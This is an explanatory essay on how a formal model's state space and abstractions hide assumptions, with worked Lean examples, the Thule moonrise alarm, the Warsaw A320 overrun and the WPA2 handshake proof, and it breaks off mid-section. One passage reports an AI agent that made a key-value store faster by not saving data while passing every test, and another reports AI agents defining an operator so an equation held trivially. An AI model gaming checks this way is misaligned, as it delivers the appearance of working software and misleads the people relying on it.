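# Modelling assumptions hidden in a formal model's state space and abstractions

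## What does a proof about a formal model establish?

In formal verification, a branch of computer science, people try to prove mathematically that a program or machine behaves as its designers want. Software usually checks each step of the proof, so errors in the reasoning are unlikely to go unnoticed. The proof is about a formal model, which is a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings. Whoever writes the model decides which quantities exist in it, how finely to divide them, how time passes and what can influence what. These decisions are assumptions about the world, even if nobody has stated them as assumptions. If one of them is wrong, the machine can be unsafe even though the proof contains no errors.

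In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith introduces the problem with a false alarm. By his account, on 5 October 1960 the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large contingent of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The moon had risen, and the station's radar was picking up its own pulses reflected from it. Nobody launched a counter-attack, and Smith credits common sense, since tensions were not especially high, the system was new, and Khrushchev was in New York.

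Official accounts give a more mundane reason. Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an Air Force history, reports that the moonrise set off what was then the highest alarm level at NORAD, the North American air defence command, and that staff treated the alarm as false because no predictions of impact points followed. *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, agrees. As Wright (2015) points out in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, accounts differ on whether the people in charge were calm or close to panic.

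The Air Force's 1957 requirement, which Ray summarises, called for a system that would reject false alarms caused by meteors and atmospheric phenomena. According to Time's *Reaching for the Moon*, the moon's echoes came back from 240,000 miles away after 2.6 seconds and looked on the screens just like reflections from much nearer missiles. An echo from the edge of the search radar's estimated range, 2,500 nautical miles, takes about three hundredths of a second. In effect, the system treated a strong echo as coming from something within a few thousand miles, and its model of the sky did not include a huge reflector some eighty times farther away. *BMEWS* (McManus 1996), a former technician's memoir of the Thule site, gives a somewhat different account, in which the angles, speeds and Doppler shifts did not fit a real threat but the volume of returns overwhelmed the computers. That would make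 it a failure of capacity as much as of recognition, but on either account nobody had planned for echoes from the moon.

### A vehicle, a wall and a theorem

Nobody had formally verified the Thule system, so the case doesn't show what a proof would have added. That is easier to see in a much smaller system. A vehicle drives straight at a wall. Its distance from the wall is d metres and its speed is v metres per second. At some moment it starts to brake, and it then slows at a constant rate b = 5 m/s² until it stops.

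The state variables of this formal model are d and v, and each state records only their values. The state space is the set of all situations the model can represent, which here is every pair (d, v) in which v is zero or more. It must include negative values of d, which represent a vehicle that has gone through the wall. Without them, no state would count as a crash, and a theorem that the vehicle never crashes would be trivially true.

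The transition relation is the rule that fixes which states can follow which. After t seconds of braking, the state (d, v) has turned into

(d − vt + bt²/2, v − bt)

for any t up to v/b, the moment at which the vehicle stops. After that nothing changes. The rule already contains a time model, an account of how time passes: time runs continuously, and the brakes grip at full strength the instant they come on.

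In formal methods, a safety property is a requirement that some bad thing never happens. Here the requirement is that d never falls below zero, so a vehicle that stops with its bumper just touching the wall counts as safe. The theorem is that if d is at least v²/(2b) when braking begins, then d never falls below zero.

The proof uses the spare distance, defined as d − v²/(2b). During braking, d shrinks at the rate v. The speed v shrinks at the rate b, so v²/(2b) shrinks at the rate 2vb/(2b), which is also v. The spare distance therefore stays constant. If it is zero or more at the start, it remains so, and d is always at least v²/(2b), which is never negative.

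At 20 m/s the required distance is 400/10 = 40 m, and the stop takes four seconds. After two seconds the vehicle has travelled 30 m and slowed to 10 m/s, and it needs exactly the remaining 10 m to stop. The bound is tight, because a vehicle that starts braking 39 m from the wall hits it at just over 3 m/s.

Published proofs of this kind are longer but have the same structure. *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) contains such a proof for a safety controller that takes over from a car's ordinary driving software. In one illustrated run, the controller intervenes after 4.15 seconds and brakes at 5 m/s². The proof uses an invariant, a condition that stays true through every cycle of the controller. The invariant is that the distance to the critical point is never less than the distance that full braking needs. KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for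 systems that mix computer decisions with continuous motion, checked the proof. Because the system's parameters are symbols instead of fixed numbers, one proof covers infinitely many designs.

The theorem needs its starting condition, however good the controller is. *A Complete Axiomatization of Quantified Differential Dynamic Logic for Distributed Hybrid Systems* (2012) gives the example of several cars on a road. If their initial speeds and distances are incompatible, even braking cannot prevent a crash. The starting condition is an explicit assumption, stated as an "if" at the beginning of the theorem.

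*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) applied the same prover to a car controlled by a neural network. Its largest proof has 25,689 steps, which the software completed in about 16 seconds. There is little reason to doubt any of those steps, but none of them is a measurement of a real car.

### Smith's argument

Smith made more or less that last point in 1985 to a congress of physicians worried about accidental nuclear war. To design a computer system, he argues, people first form a model of the problem and then write the program in the model's terms. A system that doses drugs needs a model of the patient, perhaps one in which absorption is proportional to body weight. Traffic lights depend on a model of traffic, and they have trouble with bicycles, which contain too little metal to trigger the detectors under the road.

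Every such model is an abstraction that drops some details and merges others. Smith accepts this, since a description that left nothing out would be useless for reasoning. The omissions matter because computers also act. They land aircraft and inject drugs, and these actions take place in the whole world, including the parts the model's builder left out.

Model theory, a branch of logic, studies how descriptions and programs correspond to a model, but Smith writes that there is no theory of how the model corresponds to the world. A proof of correctness therefore shows only that a program fits a specification written in terms of the same model. Smith thinks "correctness" is a misleading word for this, even an immoral one, and proposes "relative consistency".

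In the braking example, the program might be a rule that applies the brakes before d falls below v²/(2b), and the specification is that d stays at zero or more. The proof shows that the rule meets this specification in the model. It does not show whether a real vehicle moves as the formulas for d and v prescribe. The difference between the formal model and the world in which the system runs is called the model gap, and readers cannot tell from the proof whether that gap is harmless or fatal.

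Smith separates this from the more familiar problem of a specification that fails to capture what its writer wanted. For example, a program specified to return two numbers whose product is 14 may be provably correct and still return 1 and 14, because the writer forgot to exclude the trivial answer. The first test run will probably reveal that mistake. In the moonrise case, everyone at Thule wanted the right thing, an alarm for missiles and for nothing else, and Smith sees no reason to think that writing a formal specification and proving the program correct would have brought the moon to anyone's attention.

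When Smith says there is "no theory" of the relation between model and world, he means that knowledge of how well a model fits the world comes from experience rather than from proof, so the theorem's certainty does not extend to it. Brake engineers, for example, measure deceleration on wet and dry roads, and Smith himself says that people come to trust programs mostly by using them for a long time in their intended settings. Simulation does not avoid this problem, he adds, because a simulation is also defined in terms of a model. He still considers verification useful, because trying to prove something forces people to spell out the model, and they find many bugs in the attempt.

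He closes with the warning that "there will always be another moon-rise", and later events at Thule bear him out. Ray reports that after the moon, false alarms came from vehicles driving near the radar reflectors and from signal generators used in maintenance, and then from orbiting satellites and their fragments. Engineers found a remedy for each, and they were able to learn from experience in this way because the alarms did no lasting harm.

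### Ladkin's objection

Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist who studies aircraft accidents, thinks Smith's conclusion is far too drastic. Part of the disagreement in *Limiting Program Verification* (Ladkin 1996) is about what "proven correct" means. Ladkin writes that he would certainly sleep more easily if all these systems really were proven correct, since a proof of correctness would mean that they are correct. He also makes three substantive arguments.

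The most direct objection is a counterexample. Some programs compute purely mathematical functions, such as the greatest common divisor of two small whole numbers. These programs don't need a model of any part of the world, and people can establish that the requirement itself is right. The chip could still break, so Ladkin weakens the claim to "either the hardware has failed or the result is correct". Smith partly concedes the point, since he calls the relation between model and world relatively unproblematic in mathematics.

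Ladkin then borrows from Bishop Berkeley's criticism of John Locke, who is usually read as saying that people perceive only ideas of things and never the things themselves. By the same reasoning, designers with access only to models could never tell whether a model resembled anything. If they can tell, they have some access to the world itself and can in principle describe it directly in the specification.

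Smith says that abstraction does a certain amount of violence to its subject. Ladkin answers that leaving things out need not make a statement any less true. His example is that his jacket is red, whether or not he also mentions its size or its pockets.

The counterexample shows that Smith's thesis does not hold for every program, so the claim that "no proof can ever show that a system does what we intend" is false. But it offers little reassurance about vehicles, and Ladkin does not claim that it does. He names the drug dispenser and the missile-warning system as cases where it may be impossible to establish precisely whether the system does what users intend, and he calls requirements the logical weak point.

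The jacket argument fails for the transition relation, which is the part of a model that matters most here. "The vehicle is 40 metres from the wall" is like "the jacket is red" in that it stays true whatever else is left out. But a transition relation gives the next state as a function of d, v and the time elapsed, so it implies that nothing else makes a difference. If the rule for how the car moves omits the slope of the road, it implies that slope has no effect on braking. Describing the world directly, as Ladkin recommends, does not help, because the direct description would have the same gap.

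His technique for hardware has a similar limit. Writing "either the brakes deliver less than 5 m/s², or the vehicle stops in time" is worthwhile because it states an assumption that readers can then question. But somebody has to think of the exception first, and in September 1960 no one at Thule would have thought to add "or the moon is rising".

A reasonable answer is close to the one the logician Jon Barwise gave in 1989. *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* discusses a bitter dispute over whether program verification is possible, and traces much of the heat to what Barwise calls the Fallacy of Identification, mistaking a mathematical model for the thing it models. Theorems about a model carry over to the world if the model fits well enough. Usually nobody can prove that it does, but people can have good evidence for it, as they do throughout applied mathematics. Barwise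 thinks the evidence is good for models of computers, because people built the machines and understand them. It is much weaker for models of the environment and the user, and many so-called bugs are really situations that no one anticipated. The braking theorem therefore establishes a conditional, as securely as anything can be established: if the vehicle moves as the model prescribes and has 40 metres when it starts braking from 20 m/s, it will not hit the wall.

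### Guaranteed safe AI

The same conditional is central to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which proposes giving advanced AI systems quantitative safety guarantees built from three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the world outside it. The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable, where "safety" covers the most important requirements of any kind, not only "something bad never happens". The verifier uses the world model to prove that the system meets the specification or, failing that, to bound the probability of harm. For the vehicle, the equations of motion are the world model, "d is never negative" is the specification, and KeYmaera X can serve as the verifier. It is disputed whether a world model of anything as complex as human society could be good enough,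 but Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees depend on the world model. They reply to sceptics that any strategy for safe AI rests on beliefs about the world that may be wrong, and that a world model makes these assumptions explicit. The vehicle's model makes only some of its assumptions explicit. The value b = 5 m/s² appears in the formulas, where anyone can challenge it, but the assumption that only d, v and b matter to the stopping distance is not written anywhere in the model.

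## Why does a list of a proof's dependencies miss the modelling choices?

Anyone who doubts a machine-checked proof can have the software list what the proof depends on. In Lean, a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs as code, an axiom is a statement accepted without proof. The command `#print axioms` prints the name of every axiom a theorem relies on, whether directly or through other theorems. According to the course note *Can you prove that a proof doesn’t use a specific axiom?* (2026), the command finds these axioms by searching the syntax of the finished proof, without regard to what the proof means.

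The printed list rarely has more than three names. `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other, `Classical.choice` picks an element from any non-empty type, and `Quot.sound` lets related elements count as equal. The Lean manual describes all three as standard and benign. Other names deserve a closer look, because `sorryAx` means somebody skipped a step, and an unfamiliar name usually means the author added an axiom, which makes the theorem only as reliable as that axiom.

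### The braking theorem in Lean

In slightly simplified Lean, the braking model and its theorem look like this:

```
structure State where
  d : ℝ    -- distance to the wall, in metres
  v : ℝ    -- speed, in metres per second

def brake (b t : ℝ) (s : State) : State :=
  { d := s.d - s.v * t + b * t^2 / 2,
    v := s.v - b * t }

theorem no_crash (b t : ℝ) (s : State)
  (hb : 0 < b)
  (ht : 0 ≤ t ∧ t ≤ s.v / b)
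  (hd : s.v^2 / (2 * b) ≤ s.d) :
  0 ≤ (brake b t s).d
```

`State` is a record type with two fields, and `ℝ` stands for the real numbers. Lean ignores the comments after the dashes. The function `brake` is the transition relation, with the same formulas as before. The hypotheses `hb`, `ht` and `hd` require that b is positive, that t lies between the start of braking and the stop, and that the vehicle has enough room. The last line is the conclusion.

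The proof uses the spare distance again. After t seconds, the distance to the wall is

(d − v²/(2b)) + (v − bt)²/(2b)

The first term is the spare distance, which `hd` makes at least zero, and the second is never negative.

For this theorem, `#print axioms` lists at most the three standard axioms. The output contains nothing about a level, dry road, brakes that grip instantly, or the absence of other vehicles. It also omits `hb`, `ht` and `hd`, because they are hypotheses in the theorem's statement and the command collects only axioms.

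*KAPPA* (2026) describes a system for checking the proofs in statistics papers, including a tool that gives a richer list by also reporting which hypotheses a proof uses. Here it would report `hb` and `hd`, but the list would still not include the road. It would also leave out `ht`, since the proof above never needs it. (Without `ht`, the formula has the vehicle stop and then roll backwards, away from the wall.) Such lists are useful but not unique, because a different proof might use different hypotheses.

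Lean's own manual describes a series of increasingly strict checks, and even after the strictest one it lists human error in the theorem's statement as a remaining risk. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, guidelines for people announcing a proof, separates the axiom check from the question "does your work prove what you claim". An expert has to answer the second by reading. One of its examples is that anybody can write down some complicated statement, name it `TheRiemannHypothesis`, and prove that instead.

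### Sentences and vocabulary

Axioms and hypotheses are sentences in a formal language, so they can be true or false, and people can deny them. The denial of `hd`, for instance, is another sentence, which says that d is less than v²/(2b). A tool can list these sentences because they appear in the text.

Type definitions such as `State` instead fix the vocabulary. With the definitions above, people can write sentences about distances, speeds, times and the number b. There is no word for slope, so neither "the road is level" nor "the road is steep" can be written. When a variable is missing, the formal system has no sentence about it, true or false, so the listing has not overlooked a false axiom.

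In Lean, the missing assumption that "only distance and speed matter" becomes something like "any two states with the same `d` and the same `v` are equal", which follows immediately from the definition of `State`. A risky claim about cars has become a trivial theorem about pairs of numbers. The assumption still has consequences, because no function on `State` can treat a vehicle on a hill differently from one on the flat with the same distance and speed.

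The risky claim is that two actual vehicles with the same distance and speed will brake alike, but Lean contains only mathematical objects. *AxQM* (Yin, Taylor and colleagues, 2026), a set of 1,019 proof tasks from a quantum computing textbook, makes the same point about physics that Smith makes about programs: a proof assistant cannot check the step from physical objects to the mathematical objects that model them, "even in principle".

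### How much trace a choice leaves

The braking theorem states its starting-distance requirement as a hypothesis, `hd`. Anyone who reads it learns that the vehicle needs v²/(2b) metres and can check whether the vehicle has that much room.

Instant braking is harder to spot because it sits in the definition of `brake`, where the speed is v − bt from the first moment. It is not stated as a hypothesis and no tool will list it, but a reader can point to the symbols that encode it. The same is true of the `ℝ` in `State`, which makes every distance exact. The *Axioms* chapter of Lean's manual has a small example of how little a listing reveals about definitions. A function that adds three to a number depends on no axioms, and the listing would be the same if it added four.

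A definition can hide a great deal of physics in this way. Yin and colleagues take the exercise of showing that a particle which accelerates constantly from rest covers a distance quadratic in time. They define the distance travelled as at²/2, then prove that it equals at²/2. Lean accepts this with no gaps and no new axioms, but the proof has no physical content. The definition of `brake` has a milder form of the same problem, because it writes in the formula for the motion instead of deriving it. Yin and colleagues would start from an unknown trajectory and state as hypotheses how its derivatives behave. This would be a clear improvement, because "the vehicle slows at the constant rate b" would become an explicit hypothesis that a reader could dispute for a wet road. But `#print axioms` would print the same names as before, and the new hypothesis would not specify the roads on which it holds.

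A proof often rests on some assumptions that a tool can list and others that it cannot. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) attached machine-checked proofs to the fixes for 500 real software bugs. One bug was in matplotlib, a plotting library, which cut off part of a histogram because it computed the plot's bounds from a simplified set of points. The fix calls another function that the team did not verify, so they wrote an axiom stating that, in a certain mode, the function returns all the points in order. A list of the proof's dependencies includes that axiom by name. The same formalisation represents the coordinates as exact fractions, while matplotlib uses floating-point numbers, which round and can hold the value "not a number". That choice is part of the coordinates' type, so no such list shows it. Ma and colleagues write that no formal guarantee can tie the formal version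 to the running code, and they instead compare the two on at least 100,000 generated inputs.

Other modelling choices leave no trace in the text. The braking model has no symbol for the road's slope, a second vehicle, the temperature of the brakes or a person in front of the wall. *The Future of AI-assisted Physics* (2026) introduces a deliberately minimal Lean model of a particle, without charge, spin or helicity, and recommends documenting the model's scope next to the definition. This is good practice, but it works for particles because physicists already know that particles have these properties.

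The line between a choice in a definition and a choice that leaves no trace is a bit blurry. Someone who is already thinking about slopes will notice that `State` has no field for them, but nothing in the definition would prompt anyone else to look for one.

### Reading the definitions

One could reply that a careful reader doesn't need a list, because the definitions are in plain view. Tools can also find the definitions a reader needs to check. *Lean Atlas* (Yanahama and Sannai, 2026) gives an algorithm that follows the links from a theorem to the definitions in its statement, then to the definitions inside those. It drops everything that only the proof uses, since a proof cannot change what its theorem means. For one theorem about Brownian motion, this cuts 227 items to 14. For the braking theorem, it would leave `State`, `brake` and the theorem itself, which take about a minute to read.

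Reading does catch serious mistakes. In *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE*, Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026) supervised AI agents that wrote 126,367 lines of Lean for a theorem in quantum complexity theory. An early draft defined an operator as the expression the published paper proves it equals, so the equation held by definition. Comparing the draft with the paper exposed this, and the agents then had to prove the equation properly. At the end, one of the original theorem's authors audited the main statements, and the team reviewed the definitions down to Lean's primitives.

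Checking the definitions is also hard work. *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part* (2026) reports that experts who reviewed an AI-written formalisation found the definitions to be its weakest part, and that the definitions did not noticeably improve after the review. Yanahama and Sannai's shortcut helps least where most of the content is in definitions. It removes on average 94 to 99 per cent of the items to read in projects that consist mainly of proofs, but 69 per cent in a physics library and 27 per cent in a cryptography project. A detailed model of a road or a city would consist mostly of definitions, so the shortcut would probably leave a lot to read.

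A more basic limit is that readers of `State` have no document that sets out everything that affects a stopping distance. Lu and colleagues could compare the code with a paper, which contained the formula missing from the draft. Yanahama and Sannai argue that their selection includes everything *in the project* that can affect a theorem's meaning, which is as much as one could ask of a tool that reads code. Patient readers can therefore find every choice that is visible in a definition, but they have to rely on what they already know about cars to notice the choices that leave no trace in the code.

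### Enlarging the language

A better objection is that any particular gap can be filled. If the language has no term for the road surface, we can add one, such as the coefficient of friction μ between tyres and road. On level ground, grip limits the deceleration to μg, where g = 9.81 m/s² is gravitational acceleration. We then add the hypothesis b ≤ μg to the theorem, which for b = 5 m/s² requires μ to be at least about 0.51. On a wet road with μ = 0.4 the hypothesis is false, as it should be, because the vehicle can then decelerate at 3.9 m/s² at most and needs 51 m to stop instead of 40 m.

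This works for every choice named so far:

| Choice | New word | Hypothesis that readers can now see | What the larger language takes for granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road | friction μ | b ≤ μg | Every wheel has the same grip, all the way to the wall |
| Level road | slope angle θ | θ = 0 | One angle describes the whole stretch of road |
| Instant braking | delay τ | vτ + v²/(2b) ≤ d | After the delay, the brakes reach full strength at once |
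| One vehicle | list of other vehicles | the list is empty | Only vehicles can get in the way |

Douglas (2026), in *Axioms for physical reasoning*, turns the idea into a method. The test case is the Seiberg–Witten solution, a result in quantum field theory that physicists trust although a rigorous proof is out of reach. Douglas writes the physical premises as eight named hypotheses, H0 to H7, and collects in one dictionary the definitions that link physical terms to mathematical objects. No physics may hide in a mathematical definition. The remaining trust then rests on a short list that people can inspect. (Douglas recommends `#print axioms` as the audit, but keeps the physics in hypotheses, so readers will find H0 to H7 in the theorems' statements and not in the command's output.)

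Units of measurement can be treated the same way. In `State`, metres are mentioned only in a comment, so Lean would not report an error if a programmer entered a value in feet. *Lean4Physics* (2025) builds a system of physical units into Lean, which makes the unit part of the formal text.

All of this is worth doing, and it shows that each assumption in the table can be stated in a sentence. But the table would still need its last column. Making μ a single number assumes that there is no patch of ice halfway to the wall. A modeller can replace μ with a function of position, but doing so still assumes that grip doesn't change as the tyres heat up. Each repair adds new vocabulary with its own omissions. Even Douglas's list has a small example in H0, which fixes what data a theory of this kind consists of. In Lean, the content of H0 is a data type, much like `State`, and it is on the list because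 Douglas thought to put it there.

### The qualification problem

John McCarthy, in *Circumscription* (1980), calls a closely related difficulty the qualification problem. Suppose a program needs a rule for when a rowboat will get people across a river. The oars and rowlocks must be present and unbroken, and they must fit each other. You can keep adding conditions until the rule is almost impossible to apply, and somebody will still think of another.

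McCarthy's main example is an old puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. Saul Amarel had reduced the puzzle to a state space in which each state is three digits, giving the numbers of missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank. The puzzle begins at 331 and ends at 000, eleven crossings later.

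This state space doesn't follow logically from the text of the puzzle. To show this, McCarthy imagines a man who proposes to walk half a mile upstream and cross by a bridge. When the puzzler excludes bridges, the man suggests a helicopter, and then a winged horse. When told the standard solution, he objects that the boat might leak or that a sea monster might swallow it. None of these things contradicts the text, but any of them would invalidate Amarel's digits, which have no place to record a leak, for example.

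McCarthy calls it cheating to add to the puzzle that there is no other way across the river and that nothing can go wrong with the boat, since people solve it without any such addition. He also suspects that the only version without loopholes might amount to a description of Amarel's state space in English. If he is right, a complete list of the hypotheses behind a state space would do little more than restate it.

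His own solution enlarges the language on purpose. It introduces "somethings" that can prevent the use of a boat, together with the rule that a boat works unless something prevents it. Circumscription is then a formal way to conjecture that the only obstacles are those that the known facts imply. For a property P and a collection of facts A about it, the conjecture has the form

if A(Φ) and ∀x (Φ(x) → P(x)), then ∀x (P(x) → Φ(x))

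where Φ can be any property that one cares to substitute and A(Φ) is A with Φ in place of P. Say P(x) means "x prevents full braking", and the facts are that ice does and that worn brake pads do. Substitute "x is ice or worn pads" for Φ(x). Both conditions hold, and the conclusion is that nothing else prevents full braking.

That sentence is in the language, where people can see it and dispute it. In ordinary logic, adding facts never removes a conclusion, so `no_crash` remains a theorem whatever anyone learns about the weather. Under circumscription, adding a fact can remove a conclusion. If we add that oil on the road prevents full braking, "nothing else does" no longer follows. McCarthy admits that, taken literally, the rule seems to mean only that a tool works unless it doesn't. And while a puzzle has no unmentioned bridges by convention, someone on a real river bank would have to treat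 the conclusion as a hypothesis.

Some of McCarthy's contemporaries suggested using probabilities instead, since a bridge is unlikely. McCarthy replies that people settle on the normal reading of the puzzle before bridges and sea monsters occur to them, so these possibilities are not in the sample space and have no probability. His reply is more convincing for the puzzle than for cars, because accident records include failed stops from causes that nobody had listed. An engineer can use those records to estimate the chance of "something else" for familiar vehicles on familiar roads. No such records exist for a new kind of machine.

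People often manage with incomplete descriptions. Smith imagines a contract for refrigerators that sets limits on temperature, power and cost. The buyer would also object to a refrigerator that weighed more than a ton or flung projectiles when the door opened, but no one writes this down, because people read contracts with common sense. Software specifications don't have this protection. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent whose task was to speed up a key-value store, a program that saves data and returns it on request. The agent made the store six times faster by not saving the data. The values in the benchmark were predictable, so the program could regenerate them, and it passed every correctness test.

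Krentsel and colleagues, citing McCarthy, conclude that expanding any model only shifts the question to whether the expanded model is faithful. They also argue that nobody can certify that the gap between model and world is closed when the world is open and changing. Expanding a model is still useful, because adding a friction hypothesis to the theorem makes explicit that the result may not hold on a wet road. But modellers have to use evidence about roads and brakes to decide when to stop, because they can't establish from inside the formal system that its vocabulary is complete.

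Krentsel and colleagues allow an exception for tightly bounded cases. One example is a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers, where the only requirement is the right sum, modulo 256, under fixed rules of Boolean logic. The model can include all 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, and nothing relevant is left out. But a model used to check whether the circuit still adds correctly when it gets hot would also have to include temperature.

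## What does the choice of state variables assume?

As with the adder and its temperature, every list of state variables is adequate only if the listed variables are enough to determine which next states are possible. This is called the closure assumption. The braking model records only distance d and speed v, so it is accurate only if their values at one moment determine which values are possible at the next.

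Let w be a complete description of the vehicle, the road and everything else, and let s(w) be the part that the model records, here (d, v). Closure requires that if two complete descriptions w₁ and w₂ have s(w₁) = s(w₂), then the same recorded states can follow both. w₁ and w₂ may differ in any other way, such as the colour of the car, provided the difference never affects d or v later.

### A wet road

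Take two vehicles, each 40 m from the wall at 20 m/s with the brakes fully on. The first is on a dry road and slows at 5 m/s². The second has worn tyres on a wet road and slows at only 3 m/s². Both start in the state (40, 20), but after two seconds the first is in the state (10, 10) and the second is in (6, 14). The second vehicle needs 20²/(2 × 3) = 66.7 m to stop. It has 40 m, so it reaches the wall after about two and a half seconds, at

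√(20² − 2 × 3 × 40) = √160 ≈ 12.6 m/s

which is about 45 km/h. The proof of `no_crash` is still flawless.

If the whole road is wet and somebody knows it in advance, it is fair to say that the only mistake here was the value of b, since the theorem holds for any positive b and would have required 66.7 m with b = 3. But b is a constant in the model, so it cannot change while the vehicle brakes. If the first 20 m are dry and the last 20 m are wet, the vehicle enters the wet stretch at 14.1 m/s and hits the wall at 8.9 m/s, and no single value of b describes both stretches. A modeller could let b vary within a range, which weakens the closure assumption, but then the range has to be right.

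Some missing variables are effects of past events and are harder for a driver to see than a wet road. Brakes lose force when they get very hot, so a vehicle that has just come down a mountain pass may need more distance to stop than one that has just left the garage, even if both are in the state (40, 20). The state therefore has to include everything about the past that still affects the future. The corresponding condition in probability theory is the Markov property, which means that once you know the present state, the past makes no further difference to the probabilities of what comes next.

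Engineers can test for closure by starting several runs from the same distance and speed. If the runs diverge, the state is missing something. Agreement is weaker evidence that the state is complete, because the test covers only the conditions that varied between runs. On a test track that is always dry, for example, d and v would look sufficient even if wet roads change the outcome.

### The world and the machine

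Even where d and v would be enough, the software that controls the brakes has only sensor readings, not d and v themselves. Many cars calculate their speed from the wheels' rotation rate and the tyre size. This introduces a proxy assumption, which is that one quantity can stand for another that it merely correlates with.

Suppose somebody fits tyres 5 per cent larger than the software is set for. At a true speed of 20 m/s, the software calculates a speed of 19.05 m/s and a stopping distance of 36.3 m. If it starts braking 36.3 m from the wall, the vehicle hits the wall at about 6 m/s, even on a dry road with perfect brakes. Locked wheels are worse. They don't turn while the vehicle slides, so the software would calculate a speed of zero and a stopping distance of zero.

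Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave, who studied how engineers should write down what a system is for, developed a vocabulary for this problem. *Terminology*, a University of Waterloo course page, gives their 1997 definitions. The environment is the part of the real world that matters to the project, and the machine is the computer-based device that the project will build and connect to the environment. A designation informally describes what a basic formal term means in the environment. The designation of v might be "the speed of the car's body relative to the road".

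The machine can react only to phenomena it shares with the world. According to *Making Software Meaningful* (Meng, Namazov and colleagues, 2026), Jackson located the meaning of software in these shared phenomena and added "connection domains" for whatever lies between the machine's interface and the effect people want. In the car, the wheels and their sensors are a connection domain. The software shares the sensors' electrical pulses with the car, but not the speed of the car's body.

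On this view, a guarantee about the world has three parts. The requirement describes the world ("the vehicle never hits the wall"). The specification describes what the machine does at its interface ("the brakes come on when the *measured* distance falls to the stopping distance for the *measured* speed"). A statement about the environment has to connect the two, for example "the measured values equal the true ones". If the requirement follows from the specification and that statement, a prover can confirm it. But the software can meet its specification even when the connecting statement is false.

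### The Warsaw landing

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment. One of the pilots and one of the 64 passengers died. The aircraft's logic had prevented two of its main braking systems from operating for nine seconds after the first wheels touched down.

Ground spoilers are panels that destroy the wings' lift, and thrust reversers direct the engines' thrust forwards. Both help an aircraft to stop but are dangerous in the air, so the lock was meant to enforce a requirement something like "these devices work when the aircraft is on the ground, and only then". The machine could not detect directly whether the aircraft was on the ground, so it used signals from the landing gear.

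Retellings often mention only the wheels, but the rules were different for each device:

| Device | Condition for it to work |
|---|---|
| Ground spoilers | both main shock absorbers compressed, or wheels on both sides turning faster than 72 knots |
| Thrust reversers | both main shock absorbers compressed |
| Wheel brakes (normal mode) | wheels on both sides turning faster than a computed reference speed |

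Compressing one shock absorber took a load of at least 6,300 kg. In an ordinary landing, the aircraft's weight supplies that load almost at once. At Warsaw, the crew had added about 20 knots to their approach speed because of reports of wind shear, and they banked the aircraft to the right to counter a crosswind. Meanwhile, the wind had shifted to a tailwind. The right main gear touched down 770 m along the runway, but the wings were still carrying so much of the weight that the left gear did not register contact until 1,525 m. The spoilers and reversers unlocked only then, and the crew had no way to override the lock. The wheel brakes took about another four seconds, on a runway with a layer of water on it.

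Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, complains that much discussion of aircraft accidents is purely qualitative, which makes it impossible to judge whether an effect was important. Here the braking formula gives a rough estimate. After the left gear came down, the aircraft slowed at about 2 m/s² on average. At that rate it needed some 1,570 m to stop from 79 m/s, but only 1,275 m of runway remained. If the same deceleration had begun at first contact, at 87 m/s, the aircraft would have needed about 1,910 m and had 2,030 m. The nine-second delay may well have decided the outcome, although the margin is small and the brakes would have gripped less while the wings still carried some of the weight. The crew's decisions mattered too. At the recommended speed, both shock absorbers would probably have compressed much sooner, and the crew could have broken off the landing.

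The proxy failed in only one direction. "If the aircraft is on the ground, both shock absorbers are compressed" turned out to be false, but the converse, "if both shock absorbers are compressed, the aircraft is on the ground", remained true throughout, so a proof that the reversers never open in flight would still have held. The meaning of "on the ground" was also unclear, since an aircraft with its right wheels on the runway and its left wheels barely touching is neither clearly on the ground nor clearly in the air. The investigators recommended that Airbus look into letting crews use the spoilers and reversers in an emergency regardless of the signals.

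### A proof about Wi-Fi

In the case of Wi-Fi there was a published proof, and it stood for twelve years before anyone found an attack that got past it. WPA2 is a protocol, a fixed set of rules for exchanging messages, that encrypts the traffic between a device such as a phone and an access point such as a home router. When the phone joins the network, the two go through a "four-way handshake" to agree on a fresh session key:

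1. The router sends the phone a random number.
2. The phone picks a random number of its own. It combines both numbers with a secret that the two sides already share, usually based on the Wi-Fi password, to derive the session key. It then sends its random number to the router.
3. The router derives the same session key and sends the phone a second key, for messages to the whole network.
4. The phone installs both keys and confirms. The router then installs the session key too.

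Deriving a key and installing it are separate events. The phone has the session key once it derives it, but encrypts traffic with the key only after installing it.

In *A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (2005), He, Sundararajan and colleagues analysed the handshake in IEEE 802.11i, the standard behind WPA2, using a logic for reasoning about protocols. They proved that the session key stays secret and that each side really is talking to the other. The result holds even if an attacker tampers with messages and replays them, as the cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017).

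The model did not represent when a key is installed, because the proof was about agreeing on a key, not using it. *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, 2020) describes the model's omissions and simplifications. The model treated the handshake as running once through its messages in order, whereas the standard lets a phone go back a step and process message 3 again. It left out the properties of the encryption that follows. It included only one of the protocol's several counters, the sequence number of the group key, and assumed that this number always increases.

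One of the missing counters was the packet number. WPA2 encrypts each packet by combining it with a stream of bits, which it computes from the session key and a number that starts at zero and goes up with every packet. If two packets p₁ and p₂ use the same key and the same number, they also use the same stream k. An eavesdropper who picks up both encrypted packets can then combine them:

(p₁ ⊕ k) ⊕ (p₂ ⊕ k) = p₁ ⊕ p₂

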